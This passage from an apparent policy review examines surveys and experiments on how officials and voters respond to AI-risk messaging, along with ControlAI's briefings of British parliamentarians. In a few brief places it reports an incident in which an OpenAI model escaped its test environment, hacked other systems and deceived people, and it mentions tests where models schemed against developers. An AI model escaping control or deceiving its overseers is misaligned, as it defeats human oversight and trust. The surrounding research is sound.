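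The same officials rated 15 specific policies, and support did not change significantly for any of them. Across both years combined, 80 per cent favoured stricter data privacy rules, 72 per cent favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, and 52 per cent favoured checking hiring software for bias. Universal basic income was the only policy most of them opposed.

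One explanation is that it's easier to agree that "AI should be regulated" than to accept the drawbacks of a particular rule. But the survey was also much worse at detecting changes in support for specific policies. Each official rated only five of the 15, so about 170 people a year answered each question, and the survey could easily have missed a rise of less than 10 points. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, which recovers only some of the lost precision. Support for particular rules may have risen too, though probably not by 18 points for all of them.

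Officials became much gloomier about AI's overall effect up to 2100. They probably also became somewhat more worried about the nearer future, though the evidence for this is less clear. After correcting for the large number of comparisons, Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in any of 17 predictions about the years 2025 to 2050, such as the number of jobs or the risk of a war between great powers. This correction guards against false alarms but can hide real changes. Without it, six of the 17 predictions became more pessimistic among Democrats, and there was little sign that Republicans differed.

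Across both surveys, 52 per cent of local officials said they would not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, compared with 30 per cent who would. Hatz and colleagues conclude that the surge of attention to AI had not made officials more confident or better prepared. Most also thought their own government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Here, support for regulation rose without a matching rise in how informed officials felt, which the knowledge-deficit account would not predict. Officials who feel uninformed may even be more willing to leave the problem to a regulator. However, people judge their own knowledge poorly, and after ChatGPT officials may have learned a lot while also realising how much they didn't know.

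Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most questions about what AI would do, but Republicans were less supportive of 13 of the 15 policies. In the support model, this would mean that the parties have about the same p and L but disagree about the cost of government action or how much good it would do. A briefing that covers only the danger would then not address most of their disagreement.

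The 18-point rise in support after ChatGPT's release doesn't show how a briefing would affect officials, because many things changed between the surveys. Officials could try the new chatbots themselves, and they read far more news about AI. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before. Some officials may have learned something that persuaded them, while others noticed that their voters were worried. All of them lived through the same year, so there is no control group. The researchers also surveyed different people each year, so they couldn't see whether any individual had changed their mind. Surveying the same people twice would still not have separated these causes. The party mix doesn't explain the rise, because the second sample had slightly more Republicans, which should have lowered support. Even if new information caused the whole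 rise, it came from months of news and first-hand use rather than a half-hour briefing from a campaigner.

The survey included one small experiment on making officials think about the long term. Before asking about AI's effect up to 2100, the researchers told a random group of officials to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive then. Officials who read the prompt were about 0.12 points more positive on a five-point scale, but the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.27, so the prompt may have had no effect. The prompt added no facts about AI, so the experiment did not test the effect of informing officials.

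### How AI became partisan

State legislators were less divided over AI in its early years than their parties' records on regulation would suggest. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combined a survey from late 2021 and early 2022 with case studies of AI laws in three states. In the survey, 65 per cent of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two views of AI's social and ethical risks, 73 per cent considered them a major concern and the rest thought they would be fairly easy to address. Nearly everyone, 96 per cent, wanted AI to be carefully managed, though few politicians would be likely to say otherwise.

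Democrats and Republicans differed on questions about government power. Among Democrats, 67 per cent preferred formal regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building up the government's own AI expertise. Compute reporting depends on that expertise, because someone in government has to understand the reports.

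These figures come from only 129 of the 7,355 legislators the researchers invited. The sample had roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties had to be about 18 points to be statistically significant. The gap on formal regulation was large enough, but the parties may also have differed sizeably on questions where the researchers found no significant difference. The legislators who answered had also just received a series of emails about AI and were probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

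Jacobson and colleagues use the case studies to explain how a nonpartisan issue becomes partisan. They name four possible triggers: how politicians define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which established policy area it falls into.

In 2019, Idaho's legislators avoided a party fight over a bill on software that judges use to assess the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill's Republican sponsor first wanted to require proof that such tools were free of racial bias, but opponents denied that there was a problem. The sponsor then argued that people should at least be able to see how the software works. After an amendment removed the proof requirement, the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously, even though it stopped companies from keeping their methods secret.

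A 2019 Illinois law required employers to tell job applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent, and both parties supported it. Two years later, an amendment went beyond notice and consent by requiring some employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. One Republican supporter called the amendment "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans voted against it in each chamber, and some critics called the reporting requirement a burden on small businesses.

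The Illinois case suggests that even a reporting requirement with no enforcement provisions can lose votes. The case is an imperfect guide to compute reporting, though, because opponents may have objected more to the subject of race than to the paperwork, and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not affect any small business.

Colorado's legislators split along party lines in 2021 over a bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations testified against the bill or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and no academics appeared. The following year, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition by police and schools. More Republicans voted for this bill than for the insurance bill, including some who had spoken against the earlier one. The academics may have helped, but the bills also faced different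 opponents. Established local industries that used AI opposed the insurance bill, whereas the companies opposing the facial recognition bill made the software.

The legislators' survey answers give some support to the idea that academics can reach both parties. When Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, while Democrats were more inclined to listen to the federal government and international bodies. But both parties ranked academics second on average on the social and ethical effects of AI, and third on security and economic competition. A university researcher therefore seems a safer choice than a company or a UN official for briefing an audience from both parties.

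The triggers are a plausible but untested explanation. The researchers chose only laws that passed, so they can't say whether the same triggers caused other bills to fail. Most of the evidence also predates the current debate. Chinnu Parinandi, who studied votes on 181 state AI bills up to 2022, said in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* that the work was already dated.

AI has not become a purely partisan issue either. *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), a commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, describes two possible alliances in Congress, each drawn from both parties. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans want to constrain technology companies and slow AI development, while members of both parties whom the think tank calls more "pragmatic" want faster adoption and American leadership. That label shows which alliance the think tank prefers,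 and the piece does not report a study. If its account is right, a legislator's party will be a poor guide to how they respond to a briefing on AI risk, and their attitude to large companies may be a better one.

### Ethics, innovation and China

Legislators and the public used to talk about China less when discussing AI than its prominence today might suggest. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected tweets about AI from members of Congress and the public between 2017 and 2019, along with *New York Times* articles, and used text analysis to count how many contained each of three frames. The innovation frame covers growth and productivity, the ethics frame covers issues such as bias, rights and safety, and the competition frame covers competition with other countries, mainly China.

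| Source | Messages about AI | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| Tweets from Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 68% | 90% | 69% |

The newspaper's percentages are higher partly because a long article has room for several frames. In Congress, ethics came up as often as innovation and more than twice as often as competition. But these figures count mentions, which can be shallow. In an earlier dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) concluded that policymakers' attention to ethics was partly superficial and that they often treated it as part of their concerns about innovation and competition. For example, a politician might call for trustworthy AI because trustworthiness would help American companies sell more AI.

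Schiff also examined whether public attention to AI predicted what Congress talked about afterwards. It did for AI in general and for its economic side, but not for ethics. This is weak evidence of influence either way, because the same news story could prompt the public to tweet first and Congress to respond later, and Schiff warns against reading it as proof of cause. Still, the ethics result may discourage campaigners who hope to reach legislators by alarming their voters. The data also end in 2019, and Schiff notes that a separate AI safety frame, which would include most frontier-risk briefings, has become popular since.

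The blog post *What Washington Says About AGI* is a newer attempt to map opinion in Congress, using AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for public statements on AI by every member, and GPT-4o then scored each member from 0 to 100 on several questions. One was how seriously they took artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. The project cost a few hundred dollars.

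The models found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members, and only about 20 members who seemed to take AGI seriously, split almost evenly between the parties. Concern that AI could endanger humanity was also rare, and the members who expressed it most strongly were mostly Democrats.

Members of both parties often brought up China, but the most conservative were more likely to talk about little else. The post lists 21 members as taking AGI seriously, ten of them Republicans. Judging by its descriptions, six of the Republicans and one of the other 11 members were mainly or only worried about losing a race to China. One of those six Republicans, Representative Nancy Mace, argued that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

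Legislators who grasp how powerful AI may become will not necessarily want to restrain it, although some campaigners assume they will. In the support model, believing in AGI can raise the expected loss from a disaster, but it can also raise the expected harm from any rule that might slow American companies. A briefing that convinced Mace that AGI was close might well reduce her support for licensing. It could reduce her support for compute reporting less, because reporting doesn't delay a model's release.

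House Speaker Mike Johnson was still making the argument about China in September 2026, when he rejected a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

The post also claims that people who know the technology fear it, on the grounds that three of the members most concerned about safety have technical training. Bill Foster used neural networks in physics research in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning while in office. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, and Beyer was presumably interested in AI before he started the degree, as with the people who already knew about nanotechnology.

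The author calls the scores noisy and checked only some of them, though the quotations were mostly accurate. Nobody compared the scores with trained human readers' judgements. Members may have strong views on AI that they haven't stated publicly, and those who speak about the danger may still vote against bills that address it. The list is more useful for finding members who already care about AI than for estimating how Congress would vote.

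### Security officials and congressional aides in 2026

Specialists in national security seem much more worried than most legislators. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026 (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Of the respondents, 87 per cent had worked in the US government, including some in Congress. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent.

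The survey also asked respondents how much risk they would accept, which few other surveys do. Among those who gave both an estimate of the risk of a catastrophe and a level they would accept, 61 per cent put the risk at or above that level. This includes people whose estimate exactly matched the level they would accept. Respondents also saw enemies' misuse of AI as the greatest threat to national security, with 72 per cent ranking it in their top three.

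In the support model, people with such high estimates should favour strict measures unless they doubt that the measures would work. Many apparently have that doubt, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe wide support for "guardrails" but low confidence that institutions are ready to provide them. Guardrails could mean anything from voluntary testing to licensing, so this finding doesn't show which rules the respondents would accept.

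The respondents were not a representative sample of the national security establishment. The institute did not select them at random, and more than 93 per cent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Its partner and funder was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit known for its 2023 call to pause the training of the most powerful models. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer more than 70 questions about it, though the funding doesn't make their answers false. The report's foreword suggests that a sample of over 100 was meant to prevent bias. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for differences between people who agreed to take part and those who didn't.

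The survey's timing may also have raised the estimates. It opened just after Anthropic announced Mythos, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026). The survey had no earlier round to compare with, so nobody can tell how much Mythos changed these experts' minds.

Congressional aides, who often attend briefings in place of their bosses, have mostly been asked whether the federal government, the states or both should regulate AI. In a poll by CNCT Capitol Pulse, 57 per cent wanted both federal and state rules, and 37 per cent wanted federal rules alone. Republican and Democratic aides gave almost the same answers, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) covered the poll in February,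 when President Trump was pressing for rules that would largely exclude the states. It puts the number of aides at about 12,000, but HillFaith gives no sample size, so it is unclear how well the respondents represent them.

People on Capitol Hill also doubted that Congress would pass a federal AI framework. In an April 2026 survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 11 per cent thought the current Congress was likely to pass one, compared with 43 per cent for online protections for children. Among Democrats, only 5 per cent thought an AI framework was likely to pass. If Witte's theory of fear appeals is right, frightening briefings would work badly on people with such low expectations. The warnings and incidents that summer may have changed these expectations.

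### The missing question about compute reporting

No published survey of legislators seems to include a question about whether they support compute reporting. The closest questions are about other duties for AI companies or about regulation in general.

| Survey | Respondents | Nearest question | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and colleagues | 129 state legislators, 2021–22 | Require companies to assess the risks of certain AI products | 45% |
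| Hatz and colleagues | Local officials, 2022 and 2023 (about 340 answered this question) | Regulate to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair | 72% |
| HillFaith | Congressional aides, around early 2026 | Combine federal and state regulation of AI | 57% |

The 72 per cent figure is the least useful of these for predicting a vote, because it measures support for a goal that few people would reject, without specifying who would pay for it. The 45 per cent figure measures support for a specific duty on companies, the second most popular kind of law among those state legislators, after privacy. It might be a reasonable first guess at support for compute reporting, but the sample was tiny and responded before Biden's order and Trump's repeal gave reporting a partisan history.

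Many legislators don't know what a floating-point operation is, so without an explanation, a survey question about a compute-reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would partly measure their reaction to jargon. Explaining the term would turn the question into a small briefing. Researchers could test the effect of that briefing by giving it to a random half of the legislators. They could also give a paragraph on the dangers of frontier AI to a separately chosen random half. Comparing the four resulting groups would show whether learning about the rule or learning about the risk increases support for the rule more.

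## Experiments with the public on AI risk messages

Nobody has yet published such an experiment on legislators, but researchers have tested many AI messages on ordinary citizens, who are much easier to recruit. With 1,000 citizens in each group instead of 100 legislators, the margin of error in the earlier example would fall from about 12 points to 4.

Citizens are useful stand-ins for policymakers only if both groups respond to messages in much the same way, and some evidence suggests they do. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer analysed 162 treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public, and concluded that scholars overstate how much the two groups differ. The Danish councillors also showed about as much bias as Danish citizens.

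However, an experienced legislator may already know the arguments about AI, and a citizen who tells a survey that the government should regulate AI, unlike a legislator, never has to defend that answer. Having to justify their judgements may even affect the two groups differently, as it seemed to among Danes. Because of party discipline, a legislator who finds a message convincing may still vote as the party leaders want.

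Legislators tend to be richer and better educated than their voters. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others, but were keener for governments, rather than companies, to set the rules. Surveys of the public may therefore overstate how much innovation legislators would give up for safety.

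### Messages that raise concern

An event at Harvard University in March 2026 resembled a campaign briefing more closely than most experiments do. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He then spent about 50 minutes answering questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections to the argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the views that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees reported before and after the event.

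In the survey, attendees estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and 50 and 70 are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, so the median can rise 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one range. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 attendees, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

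| How much attendees had heard about the risk before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern fits the knowledge-deficit account, which predicts the most change among people who knew least. But people reported their familiarity only after the event, which may have changed how some of them judged their earlier knowledge. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people.

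The event had no control group, and the speaker was one of the researchers, so some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted, even anonymously. The attendees had also chosen to come. Even before the talk, their median estimate was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023, and 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The event is fair evidence that an hour of discussion can immediately change newcomers' estimates, but it provides no evidence that the change lasts or leads anyone to support a particular rule.

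In a randomised experiment in May 2024 that asked about regulation, 877 Americans read a mock news article about AI's dangers, 829 read one about its benefits, and 1,330 read only a definition of AI. On seven-point scales, the article about dangers lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on areas such as jobs and health care by 0.80 points, but raised their rating of the importance of federal regulation by only 0.21. The article about benefits raised expectations by 0.40 and had no clear effect on views of regulation. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but could not apply the same test to the control group. If impatient people have different views on AI, this makes the groups less comparable. A study of briefings could have the same problem if it left out legislators who skipped them.

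Critics argue that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none. Headlines about existential risk strengthened the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

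Reading about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about it rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophes.

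A legislature can still neglect one problem for another because its time is limited. Even if every member worried about both biased hiring software and rogue AI, a hearing on one would leave less time for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

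### When information lowers concern

Using AI can make people like it more. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*) gave 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts three work tasks, including improving an email about a dispute at work. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Those encouraged to use it were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. They were no more afraid of losing their jobs, but they placed themselves further to the left and were more supportive of government-provided training.

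A company might therefore weaken a legislator's support for licensing just by letting them try a helpful assistant. A campaigner who demonstrates an AI-assisted hack could have the opposite effect, but this experiment tested only useful tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were also far weaker than today's, and people might react less warmly to a system that could do their whole job.

Good news about AI has a less certain effect on support for regulation than bad news. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy, some read that it consumes enormous amounts, and a control group read neither. The abstract reports that positive messages lowered support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies. The estimated drop was 4.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100, but it was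 not significant at the usual 5 per cent level even with a one-tailed test (p = 0.069). Negative messages raised support by 5.4 points, which was significant at that level with a one-tailed test but would narrowly miss it with a two-tailed one.

The messages changed beliefs much more than support for regulation. Positive messages raised people's ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, and negative ones lowered them by 29.4. The positive messages were mostly about energy-saving technology in buildings, and they raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. Support for a measure therefore seems to change more when the information is about that measure, as in Zelizer's briefings.

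Every version of the message also made people feel less informed, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. That result may not apply to lobbyists, because neither messenger had an obvious interest in the reader's answer.

### From opinion to action

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes, but a briefing may need to influence a vote months later. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) also examined what people did and whether the effects lasted. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician about how automation and AI would affect the economy. In the control group, which read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing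 to sign one of three petitions.

| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention, in points | Change in share willing to sign a petition, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear effect |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

Even the balanced statement raised demand for intervention, so a briefer might win some support without hiding AI's benefits. But none of the statements made people more willing to sign a petition. About 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign one, but only around 3 per cent did so when the survey gave them a link.

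About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people and found no differences in policy preferences between the groups. If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on a comparison between two of them would be about 5 points. The survey could therefore have missed an effect that had shrunk from 6.7 points to 3. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump had also won an election and the German government had fallen, which may have overshadowed anything people remembered from a short text.

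The statements mostly moved people's views towards the middle. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among people who were already pessimistic, while the pessimistic one raised worries about job losses mainly among optimists. By contrast, in the nanotechnology experiment, balanced information polarized people's views. The difference may be partly because pessimists had little room to become more pessimistic. Another reason may be that AI had not yet become a partisan issue, since respondents' political ideology made no significant difference to the effects.

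### Concrete harms and catastrophes

Campaigners disagree about whether to mention extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise against mentioning it to the public. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to dangers they have never experienced.

An October 2025 experiment tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. They found messages about jobs and children most compelling and messages about existential risk least compelling.

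This method, called maximum difference scaling, is useful when people would otherwise rate everything highly. But it only ranks messages against each other. The team didn't compare people who had read a message with people who hadn't, so the ranking doesn't show whether any message, high or low, raises support for a rule. People may also be poor judges of what would persuade them. Another reason for caution is that participants in the team's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, often thinking it was up to them to retrain.

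*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites a test by Heinrich and Witko in which presenting AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology.

The researchers behind the 18 messages work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have a professional interest in finding messages that work. But they say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act on AI themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail.

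A real incident may make catastrophe easier to believe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a script as they listen. The July script relied on warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the script fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

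In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible. The script still covered familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children before catastrophe, so it opened with the concrete themes that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend.

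The two rounds were not a controlled comparison, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For example, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Its summary omits the number of participants and the client's name. The stated result, a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", suggests that the client favours stricter rules.

In the July round, participants supported six proposals whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The six, as listed by Engagious, include government testing, incident reporting and a "kill switch". Conservatives were more receptive to specific proposals than to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. If conservative legislators think the same way, a briefer may be able to win their support for a duty to report incidents without first convincing them that AI could end the world.

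### Costs and the race with China

Opponents of AI rules often warn that such rules would slow American companies and help China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this argument a powerful political tool for limiting regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to win was to innovate, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

Few researchers have tested this argument on a random group of citizens. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) reports one early test. Some Americans read that the country should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, which did little to change their views. Others read a warning, with a quotation from Elon Musk, that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. That warning led to a 27 per cent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. A similar warning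 that quoted Stephen Hawking had no clear effect.

Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment could measure only how an added argument affected people who were already thinking about a race. Its questions covered military investment and cooperation with China, not rules for AI companies.

The closest experimental evidence on how the competition argument affects support for rules comes from Battiston and colleagues, who tested an optimistic statement promising policies to keep the country at the cutting edge of technology. The statement reduced demand for intervention by 2.6 points, but it also promised new jobs and higher productivity, so the competition argument may not have caused the drop.

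In a poll reported in Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025), 62 per cent of US voters wanted strict rules "even if it slows innovation", while 20 per cent preferred fewer rules even if that increased the risk. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than others.

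Americans care about leading in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about China taking the lead at 6 or more. People can want their country to lead and still accept some delay for safety. Engagious found a similar mixture of views among conservative men. Some worried that nothing would restrain China if America regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

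Some of the polling comes from groups with a stake in the results. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) covers a survey commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens.

Evidence on financial costs is just as indirect. In early 2026 the non-profit Fathom asked 2,036 people to rate 20 principles for a good future with AI, then tested those principles against drawbacks such as liability for companies or higher costs for taxpayers. Fathom concluded that the public's main priorities, including child safety and corporate accountability, kept their support. Axios' headline, *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), is less encouraging. Both could be right if people keep the same priorities but become less willing to pay for them.

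These polls can't show how much a drawback reduces support, because they didn't randomly choose which respondents were told about it. The phrase "even if it slows innovation" could mean a delay of a week or of five years. A better test would give some respondents a specific figure, such as the yearly cost to a developer of reporting its compute. Legislators often hear such figures from companies, so vague poll questions may understate the resistance a bill would meet.

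### Perceived risk and the choice of rules

People who worry about AI might want different rules or simply more rules. In December 2025 the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. They used a conjoint experiment, varying these features at random to measure how much each affected people's choices.

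*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports that proposals for safety beat proposals for innovation by 12 percentage points, which implies that people chose safety about 56 per cent of the time and innovation about 44 per cent. The gaps for the other two features were only about 3 points. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as a risk, thought its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally.

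These links are only correlations, so a briefing that made someone more worried might not change the rules they preferred. For instance, people who already disliked technology companies might both see more risk and want more safety. The proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so preferences about the most capable general-purpose models could differ.

Campaigners for international agreements face an additional difficulty in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Respondents in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international rules.

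### Concern without salience

Voters can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still care more about other issues. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

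Twenty-seven per cent of voters thought extinction likely, and 25 per cent both thought it likely and left AI out of their top two priorities. So only around 7 per cent of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, hardly more than the 6 per cent among all voters. If that pattern held for legislators, a briefing could greatly increase their estimate of the risk without making AI one of their priorities.

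The Argument's pollsters think the danger stays theoretical for people until it affects their own lives. Or some respondents may call extinction "likely" without really believing it. Those who do believe it may see nothing they can do about it, which, under Witte's theory of fear appeals, would lead them to avoid the subject.

General unease about AI is even more widespread. In a January 2026 poll for the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, 36 per cent of US voters considered AI "a big threat" and another 35 per cent found it "concerning". But people in the five countries that Trippenbach and colleagues studied ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

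Large majorities for AI rules may put little pressure on legislators. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 per cent of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Support differed little by party, at 88 per cent among Democrats and 83 per cent among Republicans. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements that interviewers put to them, and they give up nothing by agreeing. A legislator who opposed an off switch would disagree with most voters but might lose few votes, because hardly anyone chooses a candidate on that issue.

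Battiston and colleagues think the lack of mobilisation helps explain why politicians hesitate to campaign on AI. This could change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, expects opinion on AI to move as fast as it did on abortion if people begin to see the harm for themselves. Polls gave little warning of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans in 2022.

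## The record of campaigns that brief parliamentarians

By 5 May 2026, 125 British politicians had signed a public statement about the danger of AI, although few voters treat the subject as a priority. Most of the politicians signed after a private meeting with the campaign group ControlAI, which began in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. This is the best-documented campaign of its kind, though most of the documents come from ControlAI or people close to it.

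### Inside a briefing

ControlAI emails parliamentarians who have never heard of it, keeps emailing if they don't reply, and offers them a 45-minute meeting, usually with two of its staff. According to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), the briefer introduces the risk by showing them the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and lets them read the list of names. If the briefer opened by asserting that AI could wipe out humanity, the listener would ask a campaigner to prove it. Some parliamentarians are surprised to find Bill Gates among the signatories.

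The briefer then explains that developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line and can't easily see why it does what it does, citing tests in which models schemed against their developers. The briefer also compares AI with bridges, drugs and aircraft, whose makers have to prove that their products are safe. To suggest that voters care, the briefer points to newspaper articles and a YouGov poll in which 87 per cent wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. The briefer asks the parliamentarian to sign the campaign's own statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested.

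Some parliamentarians object that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez replies that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out too. The theory of informational lobbying suggests this is a good answer, because speaking out was costly for them.

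### What a signature commits a politician to

The statement has three short paragraphs. The first states that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, a fact that does not depend on what the signatory thinks of the risk. In the second, the signatories praise specialised AI for science and medicine but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

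That promise was in Labour's 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking for something they already campaigned on. Compute reporting, licensing and a total ban would all fit the wording. A signatory doesn't have to vote for anything or accept any particular drawback.

ControlAI wants much more than the statement requests. It seeks national laws against developing superintelligence and an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the briefers discussed a ban more directly as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. The group also had a full draft bill prepared and presented it to the prime minister's office, according to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*.

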